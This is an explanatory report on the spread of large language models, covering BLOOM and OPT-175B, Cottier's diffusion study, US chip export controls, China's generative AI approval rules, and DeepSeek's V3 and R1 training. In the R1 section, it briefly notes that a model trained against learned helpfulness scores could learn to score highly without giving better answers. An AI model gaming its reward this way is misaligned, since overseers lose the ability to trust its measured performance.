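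The researchers first trained their French model on OSCAR, a lightly filtered collection of web text that others had used for French models. When they prompted the model with *Bonjour je suis* ("Hello, I am"), it often continued with pornography, so they switched to a collection filtered for similarity to Wikipedia.

BLOOM, released in July 2022, had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It was built by BigScience, a project that started after the French national computing agency GENCI granted it time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Hugging Face and language researchers in France founded the project, then opened it to others. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed directly. The largest group came from the United States. Participants divided the work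 among 30 groups and aimed to release a large multilingual model publicly and document how they had made it.

Newer chips solved one of the main problems Le Scao and colleagues faced. In trials on V100 chips, a 104-billion-parameter model became unstable and could not recover. They suspected the number format, which could not represent very large values. The newer A100 chips supported a format with a far wider range, and the final training run took about three and a half months on 384 of them.

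Fluent speakers chose the filter settings for each language, but the collection was very uneven. Of its 1.61 terabytes of text, 1.32 were in Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan languages. Only 0.4 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000, were in Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, so their speakers' cultures probably had little influence on the model.

### Meta copies GPT-3

In the United States, Meta tried to reproduce GPT-3 so that researchers could study such a model directly. Its OPT-175B, published in May 2022, had 175 billion parameters and largely followed GPT-3's published settings. Meta also released a logbook of the training (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts on the cluster of 992 A100 GPUs. When the loss shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier saved version and resumed training with smaller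 adjustments to the parameters.

OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tasks when the prompts contained no examples, but fell somewhat behind, on average, when examples were included. Zhang and colleagues at Meta let anyone download versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but gave the full model only to researchers who applied. They argued that the whole research community should define the risks of such models, which it could do only if the models were available for study.

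### Measuring the spread

The most detailed account of how these models spread is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier researched mostly in 2022. It draws on nine case studies, including one of GPT-3, and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Cottier defined a "GPT-3-like" model as a dense model that learns to predict text from what comes before it and that took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Seven of the nine models met this definition, and Cottier included the other two, which were clearly weaker, for comparison.

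The threshold separates models that news coverage often grouped together. In the table, the compute figures come from the rule of six.

| Model | Led by | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Access to the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAGnol-XL | LightOn, with public researchers | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | smaller versions only |
| ruGPT-3-large | Sber | 0.76 billion | 80 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | open |
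| HyperCLOVA, 82-billion version | Naver | 82 billion | 150 to 300 billion | 0.7 to 1.5 × 10²³ | none |
| YaLM 100B | Yandex | 100 billion | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | open |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | none |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | about 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | on request |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face, with public agencies and volunteers | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | open, with limits on use |

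Naver's published test scores are for its 82-billion-parameter model after 150 billion tokens of training, when it was still below the threshold. Yandex's YaLM 100B was above the threshold, but Cottier apparently overlooked it and named only BLOOM and China's GLM-130B as GPT-3-like models that anyone could download.

The study distinguishes four ways a model, or the knowledge needed to build one, can reach a new developer. In open publication, the original developer makes the model or the knowledge available. In replication, a developer trains a new model with the same architecture until its scores are within 2% of the original's. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a result at least as good. In multiple discovery, two groups arrive at the same idea independently.

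Until May 2022, GPT-3-like models spread mainly through incremental research. By Cottier's count, this had produced nine such models, none with widely available parameters. OPT-175B was released that month, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could obtain it, more than had built such a model themselves. Independent discovery seems to have mattered little. Cottier thought that if OpenAI had not published its work, someone else would have taken about six months (with 90% confidence, between one and 18) to discover the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3.

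OPT-175B, published 23 months after OpenAI described GPT-3, was the first successful explicit replication of that model. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but did not disclose it until about 18 months after GPT-3. The 23-month and seven-month figures are not directly comparable, because Cottier dated OPT-175B from its publication and Gopher from the end of its development in December 2020.

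The 23-month figure also depends on what counts as a successful copy. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on the 14 tests available for both, so it only just qualified. Cottier chose the 2% limit partly because Meta called the two models comparable, and acknowledged that it was somewhat arbitrary. The figure measures how long it took for someone to want a close copy and succeed in making one. Jurassic-1-Jumbo had already matched GPT-3 in size nine months before OPT-175B.

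### What the copy cost

Cottier estimated the computing cost of each model's final training run and of the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5 to 33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3 million) |
| All computing for the project | $49 million (15 to 130 million) | $6 million (4 to 10 million) |
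| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The lower figure for OPT-175B can easily be checked against a later Meta paper, *LLaMA* (2023), which puts the run at 809,472 A100-hours, or 34 days on 992 chips. At $1.7 million, that is about $2.10 per chip-hour. The estimate for GPT-3 is much less certain, as its wide range suggests.

Better chips were the main reason for the sevenfold fall. OpenAI had used V100s, and Cottier wrote that an A100 could be up to six times as efficient. The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion operations a second, 2.5 times the V100's. It also has more memory, so chips probably spend less time passing parts of a model between them. The two chips cost about the same to rent by 2022, so each dollar paid for far more computation. Published methods and free software also made the engineering easier.

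The compute needed to match GPT-3 was about to fall again, because both models had followed the old advice on model size and data. According to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens should reach the same loss as GPT-3 using about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute.

### What helped and what got in the way

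Cottier thinks publicity about GPT-3 did the most to speed the spread of large models. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models improved with size.

The next projects relied on sponsored computing power. BigScience used Jean Zay, and the cloud company CoreWeave gave free computing to EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that also wanted to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters and was weaker than GPT-3.

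The third factor was open software for training large models. AI21 Labs used packages such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed, Naver and Meta used Megatron-LM, and BigScience combined the two. American companies therefore supplied much of the software, as well as the chips, for models that others presented as national achievements.

The biggest obstacle was access to computing power. Cottier estimated that, for a typical project, computing cost 16 times as much as salaries (between 3 and 81 times) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training data. Expertise was the next biggest obstacle. A group with about $10 million for computing would have room for mistakes, and might manage with about four people who had a combined two years of full-time experience training billion-parameter models. A group with only $2 million would need skills and hardware that perhaps three to seven laboratories in the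 world had. Cottier warned that many of these estimates could be wrong by a wide margin. The shortage of people was also worse than the salary figures suggest, since few had ever trained a model this large.

Running a model was much cheaper than building one. Cottier calculated that generating 150 million English words with BLOOM would cost about $240 in computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. An open release therefore made the technology available to many groups that could not have trained such a model.

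### Were these national efforts?

Cottier was 85% confident that no university, state laboratory, independent group or very small company had developed a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after GPT-3's release. Every such model came from a company with machine learning research and more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. This held in China too, where state laboratories worked with companies such as Huawei and Baidu.

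The finding is evidence against the idea that governments were running a race of their own. Naver and AI21 Labs built products for their own businesses, and nothing in their accounts suggests that a government directed the work. Yandex was also a commercial company. Sber, which is majority-owned by the Russian state, fits the idea better, but its ruGPT-3 models were much smaller.

BLOOM shows the limits of the finding. Cottier counted it as a partnership because Hugging Face took part, but the French state supplied the computing power, which Cottier estimates is by far the largest cost of such a project. Although most of the funding was therefore public, a company and an international group of researchers, many of them American, chose the project's aims and did the work, so BLOOM was not a French model in any narrow sense.

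Clark's point about culture is more convincing as an account of motives. Naver, LightOn and BigScience complained that large models served English first, and Sber's researchers made a similar complaint about Russian. Clark's point does not explain AI21 Labs, which entered a market for English text. On this evidence, most of the projects are better described as company or research efforts with national-language aims than as national model programmes, although governments were starting to learn what they could contribute.

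### The forecast of more secrecy

Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less openly about their language models than they had over the previous three years. Cottier expected them to do so because they wanted to protect commercial secrets and keep a lead over competitors, and because they feared regulation and misuse. Cottier welcomed the prospect, believing that slower spread would leave fewer contenders to build dangerously powerful AI. Meta's researchers and BigScience took nearly the opposite view, arguing that outsiders could not assess the dangers of models they could not examine.

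The forecast was right about the companies it named. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no parameter count, training compute or description of the dataset, all of which OpenAI had published for GPT-3. Two months later, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2. Cottier had also given a 65% chance that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models, and Google did not release the weights of its leading Gemini models.

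Cottier had reasoned that the spread of large models was easiest to limit while training was expensive and the parameters stayed private. The first major breach came in February 2023, when Meta offered the parameters of LLaMA to approved researchers and someone posted them online within about a week for anyone to copy. Cottier had left leaks out of the study because they did not seem to have contributed to the spread of models by then. Meta, and later several Chinese companies, went on to release the parameters of strong models deliberately. OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025, though not for its best model.

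## ChatGPT, American chip controls and China's crowded market, 2022 to 2024

In the autumn of 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and less than eight weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies rushed to build rival chatbots just as the best chips became harder to buy. Over the next two years the US government tightened its chip rules, and the Chinese government began to decide which chatbots the public could use.

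OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Its model descended from GPT-3, but OpenAI had trained it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, so users could ask for what they wanted without supplying worked examples. ChatGPT was free and had a very large audience within weeks. OpenAI did not offer it in China, where users needed a foreign phone number and a way around the country's internet filters.

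### The two limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the US Department of Commerce's export controls. On 7 October 2022 it issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which set two thresholds for AI chips. A chip needed an export licence for China only if it reached both.

One threshold was a score of 4,800. Exporters calculated a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it worked on. A chip could reach the limit with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The other threshold was 600 gigabytes per second for the links that carry data between a chip and its neighbours. A large model trains on thousands of chips at once. They have to exchange results in every round of adjustment, and slow links leave them idle.

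Nvidia's A100, the chip used to train GLM-130B and BLOOM, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The agency had evidently set both thresholds so that the A100 would just meet them.

Officials reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial. The rules also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so a Chinese company could not simply order an equivalent from Taiwan. Other provisions restricted equipment sales to Chinese factories making advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping those factories without a licence.

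### Nvidia's chips for China

A few weeks before the October rules, Nvidia told investors that a block on exports of its most powerful chips could cost it up to $400 million a quarter, Data Center Dynamics reported. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's computing power but had slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Verdict. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. It also said production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, so it must have started designing the chip before the rules came out.

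In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the A100's successor, the H100, cutting the link speed by about half and selling the result as the H800. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used it.

The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that both chips performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work, and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. The chips may fall further behind in the largest training runs, where the links between them matter most, but engineers can reduce the loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months. DeepSeek later trained its best-known models largely on H800s and another Nvidia chip for China, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

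Smuggling mattered less than these legal sales. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* estimated that about 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China, a small fraction of the number of A800s and H800s that SemiAnalysis counted.

### How Washington responded

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rules, announced on 17 October 2023, dropped the link threshold and required a licence for any data-centre chip with an arithmetic score of at least 4,800, which covered both the A800 and H800.

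Removing one limit would have left another way round, since a buyer could order a larger number of weaker chips. The agency therefore added a measure called performance density:

performance density = arithmetic score / area of the chip in square millimetres

A chip scoring as low as 1,600 also needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips, each would have scored about 1,660, far below 4,800, but would still have needed a licence because its density would have remained about 6.0. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that mounting several weak chips on one circuit board would not avoid the controls either, because the limits applied to the whole board. For a band of somewhat weaker chips, sellers had to notify the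 government, which would decide within 25 days whether a sale needed a full licence.

The research firm Rhodium Group took the new rules as a message to chip designers not to bother making high-performance products for China. "The rules will catch up," it wrote in *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023). Nvidia still designed the H20, which had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the band that required notice. Since the government no longer limited link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 links as fast as the H100's. The arithmetic scores in the table come from Nvidia's published speeds.

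| Chip | Arithmetic score | Links (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China, 2022 rules | Licence for China, 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | needed | needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | not needed | needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | needed | needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | about half the H100's | not needed | needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | not yet on sale | not needed |

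The 2023 rules also extended the controls to 43 more countries to stop dealers from passing chips on to China. They covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies too. CSET thought the government would probably refuse a licence to ship H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from a cloud provider based in the United States or another country not under an American arms embargo.

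In December 2024 the agency moved to limit China's ability to make its own AI chips. Its new rules restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside a processor and feed it data. The agency also added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers. The H20 stayed on sale in China until the US government restricted it in 2025.

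### Two accounts of the purpose

American officials gave military reasons for the export controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez said the agency wanted to keep sensitive technology with military uses from China's military, intelligence and security services. The rule lists the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, military planning, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

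The restrictions nonetheless applied to every buyer in China, including companies that only wanted to build chatbots. Officials said this breadth was needed because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it harder to tell civilian purchases from military ones. At a public briefing on 13 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security also linked the rules to a broader goal, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). It cited a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The bureau's later *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave two primary objectives: to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

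China objected the day after the first rules came out. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", violating the principle of fair competition and international trade rules. Mao also predicted that the policy would hurt American companies and said it "cannot hold back China's development" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, 2022).

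The military concern was probably sincere, and the same chips have both military and civilian uses. But the goal of keeping as large a lead as possible has no obvious limit, and a Chinese official could reasonably interpret it as a plan to keep China behind in general.

### The "hundred-model war"

Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Baidu showed recorded demonstrations instead of a live one, and its share price fell. Alibaba presented Tongyi Qianwen, the first of the models now known as Qwen, in April. ByteDance and Tencent followed later in the year.

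In June 2023 Baidu said that Ernie had surpassed the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in general ability, and GPT-4 in several Chinese-language skills. Fortune (2023) reported that Baidu based these claims on a test by a local state newspaper. In October Baidu said that a new version of Ernie was as good as GPT-4 overall.

Several well-known people in Chinese technology founded start-ups that spring. Wang Xiaochuan, who had created the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, started 01.AI. Yang Zhilin, who had co-founded Huawei's PanGu-α partner Recurrent AI, started Moonshot AI. They competed with two slightly older companies, Zhipu and MiniMax. The state-backed projects of 2020 to 2022 thus seem to have mattered partly because they gave people in China rare experience of running large training jobs.

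Chinese start-ups raised money largely from the country's technology giants. Zhipu said in October 2023 that it had raised 2.5 billion yuan (about $340 million) that year, and Baichuan announced $300 million the same month. Alibaba and Tencent invested in both. In February 2024 Alibaba led a round of more than $1 billion for Moonshot. These sums were large for such young companies, but far below the roughly $10 billion that Microsoft had reportedly committed to OpenAI in early 2023. Investors with cloud businesses could also offer computing power, which became more valuable to start-ups once Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips in China.

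Newcomers saved time by borrowing designs. Meta had described LLaMA's design in detail, and in July 2023 it released Llama 2 on terms that let most companies use it commercially. Baichuan said that its first model, with 7 billion parameters, had the same design as LLaMA. 01.AI's Yi-34B, released in November 2023, also used Llama's architecture. Developers noticed that 01.AI had renamed two components, and the company agreed to restore the original names.

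Critics took this as proof that Chinese firms were only copying. But a company that reuses a published design still has to find the data and pay for the training. By the rule of six, 01.AI's training run took

6 × 34 billion × 3.1 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP

or twice GPT-3's compute. Since a network's exact shape hardly affects its loss, the borrowed blueprint probably contributed little to the model's quality. It saved engineering work, and outside developers could run the new models with software they already had. Other Chinese developers did take a greater shortcut, training Meta's own parameters a little further on Chinese text.

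The Chinese press called the rush the "hundred-model war". In May 2023 a report by Chinese government research institutes counted 79 Chinese models with more than a billion parameters, and in November Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said there were 238 large models. Li called the duplication a huge waste of resources. Baidu had an interest in saying so, since it wanted customers to build on Ernie, but many of the models did much the same things, and few had a clear source of income. When a price war broke out in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97% and Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

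### Permission to launch

Chinese regulators moved nearly as fast as the companies. They published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. Seven central government agencies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their systems from producing prohibited content, including incitement to overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. They must take steps against discrimination and use training data from lawful sources. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the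 authorities.

Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator. This worked like a licence for public chatbots, though the text does not describe it as one. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the process. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, passes each application to the national office, which publishes the approved models. Companies that build an app on an approved model register separately.

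In February 2024 a national standards committee set out what an assessment should involve. Providers needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. It also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was not supposed to answer. It could refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it was supposed to answer, so a model that refused everything would fail.

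Regulators approved the first models on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the measures took effect. China Daily (2023) named eight developers: Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone that day. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies called the approval "a positive surprise", according to The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023). Alibaba opened Tongyi Qianwen to the public in September.

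*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reported that the regulator had registered 64 services by December 2023, 188 by August 2024 and 302 by December 2024. By then, another 105 products that used registered models had completed the separate registration with local offices, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### Did the rules slow Chinese firms?

Ernie Bot is the strongest evidence that China's rules slowed its AI companies. Baidu presented it in March 2023 but could not open it to the whole public until the end of August, more than five months later. For much of that time, companies did not know what the final rules would require. Staff at one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that their model had failed its first assessment for reasons they did not understand, and that the process had taken months. Engineers who were collecting forbidden keywords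 and adjusting what the model refused to answer also had less time to improve it.

The approval figures suggest that this burden did not become a lasting blockage. The regulator registered about 16 services a month from September 2023 to August 2024, then about 25 a month for the rest of 2024. The rate fell to about 15 a month in early 2025, judging by Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), but the total number of registered services had passed 700 by December 2025, according to China Services Info.

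Those totals do not show how long applicants waited, or how many failed or gave up. They also count services, so one that uses a slightly adapted version of someone else's model counts as much as one that uses a new model trained from scratch. A faster rate could mean that officials had become quicker or that more companies had applied.

The exemptions are probably stronger evidence. The measures do not apply to companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory could train its next model while it waited for permission to launch the last one. The rules may also have helped domestic firms such as Baidu, which never had to compete openly with ChatGPT at home, by keeping foreign products out. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services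 on 31 July 2023 because they lacked the licences needed in China.

The rules seem to have delayed public launches by some months in 2023 and imposed a steady burden after that. There is little sign that they slowed the training of models, where the supply of chips was a more obvious limit.

### How far behind China looked in 2024

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were possibly two years behind the leading American ones, and partly blamed the chip restrictions. In May Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the American lead at two or three years. In October Kai-Fu Lee said 01.AI's new model, Yi-Lightning, was only about five months behind OpenAI.

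The first two were judgements by well-placed people who did not tie their numbers to a particular test. Lee's evidence was Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Yi-Lightning had just overtaken the May version of GPT-4o there. The result was real, but visitors to the site mostly judge short conversations, and a pleasant style can win votes. Lee was also selling the model. And OpenAI had already released a newer model, o1-preview, in September. It worked through hard problems at length before answering and was much stronger than GPT-4o in mathematics.

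A comparison with GPT-4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, gives a capability gap of about 18 months, which is between these estimates. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, scored 86.1% in September 2024. Multiple-choice questions are a narrow measure, and many of these had been on the web for years, so models could have been trained on them.

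Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, using about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, Alibaba nearly matched GPT-4's score with less than half the compute, helped by eighteen more months of published research and better data. Chip controls had made computing power scarcer in China, but the amount needed to reach a given level of performance was also falling.

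After the 2023 rules, CSET's researchers wrote that Chinese companies would have to rely on stockpiles and weaker chips, and that the effect on China's large models was an open question. In May 2024, Schmidt estimated the American lead at two or three years. Six months later, Schmidt told an audience at Harvard that Chinese developers were catching up, and admitted having expected the chip restrictions to hold them back.

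## DeepSeek and China's turn to open weights, 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the model DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and let anyone download its parameters. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version trained to reason through hard problems. A week later Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in value of any company in American stock market history. Most leading Chinese developers soon released open weights too, and by early 2026 their models dominated the available measures of open-model use.

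### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computing power

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion on each token. Nearly every layer contains 256 small expert networks, plus a shared one that processes every token. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a component called the router scores each expert by comparing this list with one stored for that expert. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those from higher-scoring experts.

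Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. This overloads some chips while others sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. Developers had usually dealt with this by adding a penalty to the loss, which can make the model worse at predicting text. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek mostly avoided the penalty by adding a small adjustment to each expert's score. The adjustment goes down when an expert is overloaded and up when it is underused. It affects which experts the router picks, but not how much their outputs count.

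The model's experts were spread across servers, so the chips spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to no more than four servers and scheduled the work so that the chips could calculate on one batch while exchanging data for another.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory its model needs to generate text. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, so long conversations fill up the chips' memory. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version and rebuilds the keys and values from it. This takes 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for a standard design of the same dimensions.

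Most of the training arithmetic used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range, and a single very large value can force the software to round many small ones to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affected only the others in its group. It also added up results in a more precise format and did not use 8-bit numbers for the most sensitive parts of the network. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that with 16-bit training.

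### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the rule of six applied to the active parameters, the training compute was

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about ten times GPT-3's. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the whole run, assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, and arrived at $5.576 million.

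The chip-hours are plausible. The main stage of training took 2.664 million of them, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion useful operations a second, roughly 17% of an H800's top speed with 8-bit numbers. Costs had also been falling before DeepSeek-V3. At the cost per operation that Cottier estimated for Meta's copy of GPT-3, DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $18 million. It cost a third of that, a large improvement but smaller than the sevenfold fall in cost per operation between GPT-3 and Meta's copy.

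The $5.6 million covers only the official training run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips. DeepSeek-V3 learned part of its reasoning from the outputs of an early R1 model, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for the last stage of training can hardly include the computing used to build that model. For GPT-3, Cottier estimated that computing for the whole project cost about four times as much as the final run. The same ratio would give about $23 million for DeepSeek-V3, though nobody outside the company knows the real figure. It is therefore fair to compare the $5.6 million with the $12 million that Cottier estimated for GPT-3's final run, but not with an American company's annual budget.

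### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model, and it kept the model's full reasoning hidden. DeepSeek described how it trained its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and also released the model's parameters.

DeepSeek started from the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text. It gave this model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before giving an answer. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Software then compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format. Each attempt then received a score relative to the rest of its group:

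A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying examples.

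DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems, or more than five million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's reasoning became longer, and it began to go back over its steps and try other approaches. At one point, it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. Nobody had given it examples of this, but V3 had already been trained on much human writing about mathematics, so the new training may have reinforced patterns from that text.

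This first model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was poor at ordinary writing. DeepSeek began training R1 with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered accuracy. After more training on selected answers and general writing, it did a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

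No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so DeepSeek trained other models to score helpfulness. It used these scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 training rounds, because with longer use the model being trained could learn to score highly without giving better answers. The method therefore works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result.

DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at only about $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. It also used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, some small enough to run on a personal computer.

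### What changed in January 2025

DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December with little effect on the markets. After R1's release, investors seem to have concluded that AI companies might need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in value, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. Gul (2026) wrote in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that American technology stocks together lost about $1 trillion. The fear about chips proved wrong, at least for the next few years. Companies kept buying them, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the crash.

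President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. In February a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced a bill to ban the company's app from government devices. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. People also argued over whether the export controls had failed. V3 is weak evidence that they had, because H800s had been legal to sell to China and the stricter rules of October 2023 had had little time to work.

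In China, DeepSeek went from a little-known laboratory to a national champion. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium in January 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) says that by March at least 72 local government agencies had reportedly put versions of its models into their systems.

Other developers came under pressure to open their models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family. Licences also became looser. Meinhardt and colleagues write that DeepSeek's terms for V3 restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. DeepSeek then released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell a model with almost no conditions. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 under the similarly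 permissive Apache 2.0 licence, after putting tighter limits on some versions of Qwen2.5.

### Why companies give models away

The best evidence that openness builds a reputation comes from Moonshot AI. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open the later ones, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that those models were good and cheap. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after it released Kimi K2.5 (CnTechPost, *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch*, 2026). K2.5 was also a better model than the first Kimi, so openness doesn't explain all of Moonshot's success.

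DeepSeek released its models' weights partly out of pride. Liang told a Chinese interviewer that China should "gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding" on Western research, according to a translation quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*.

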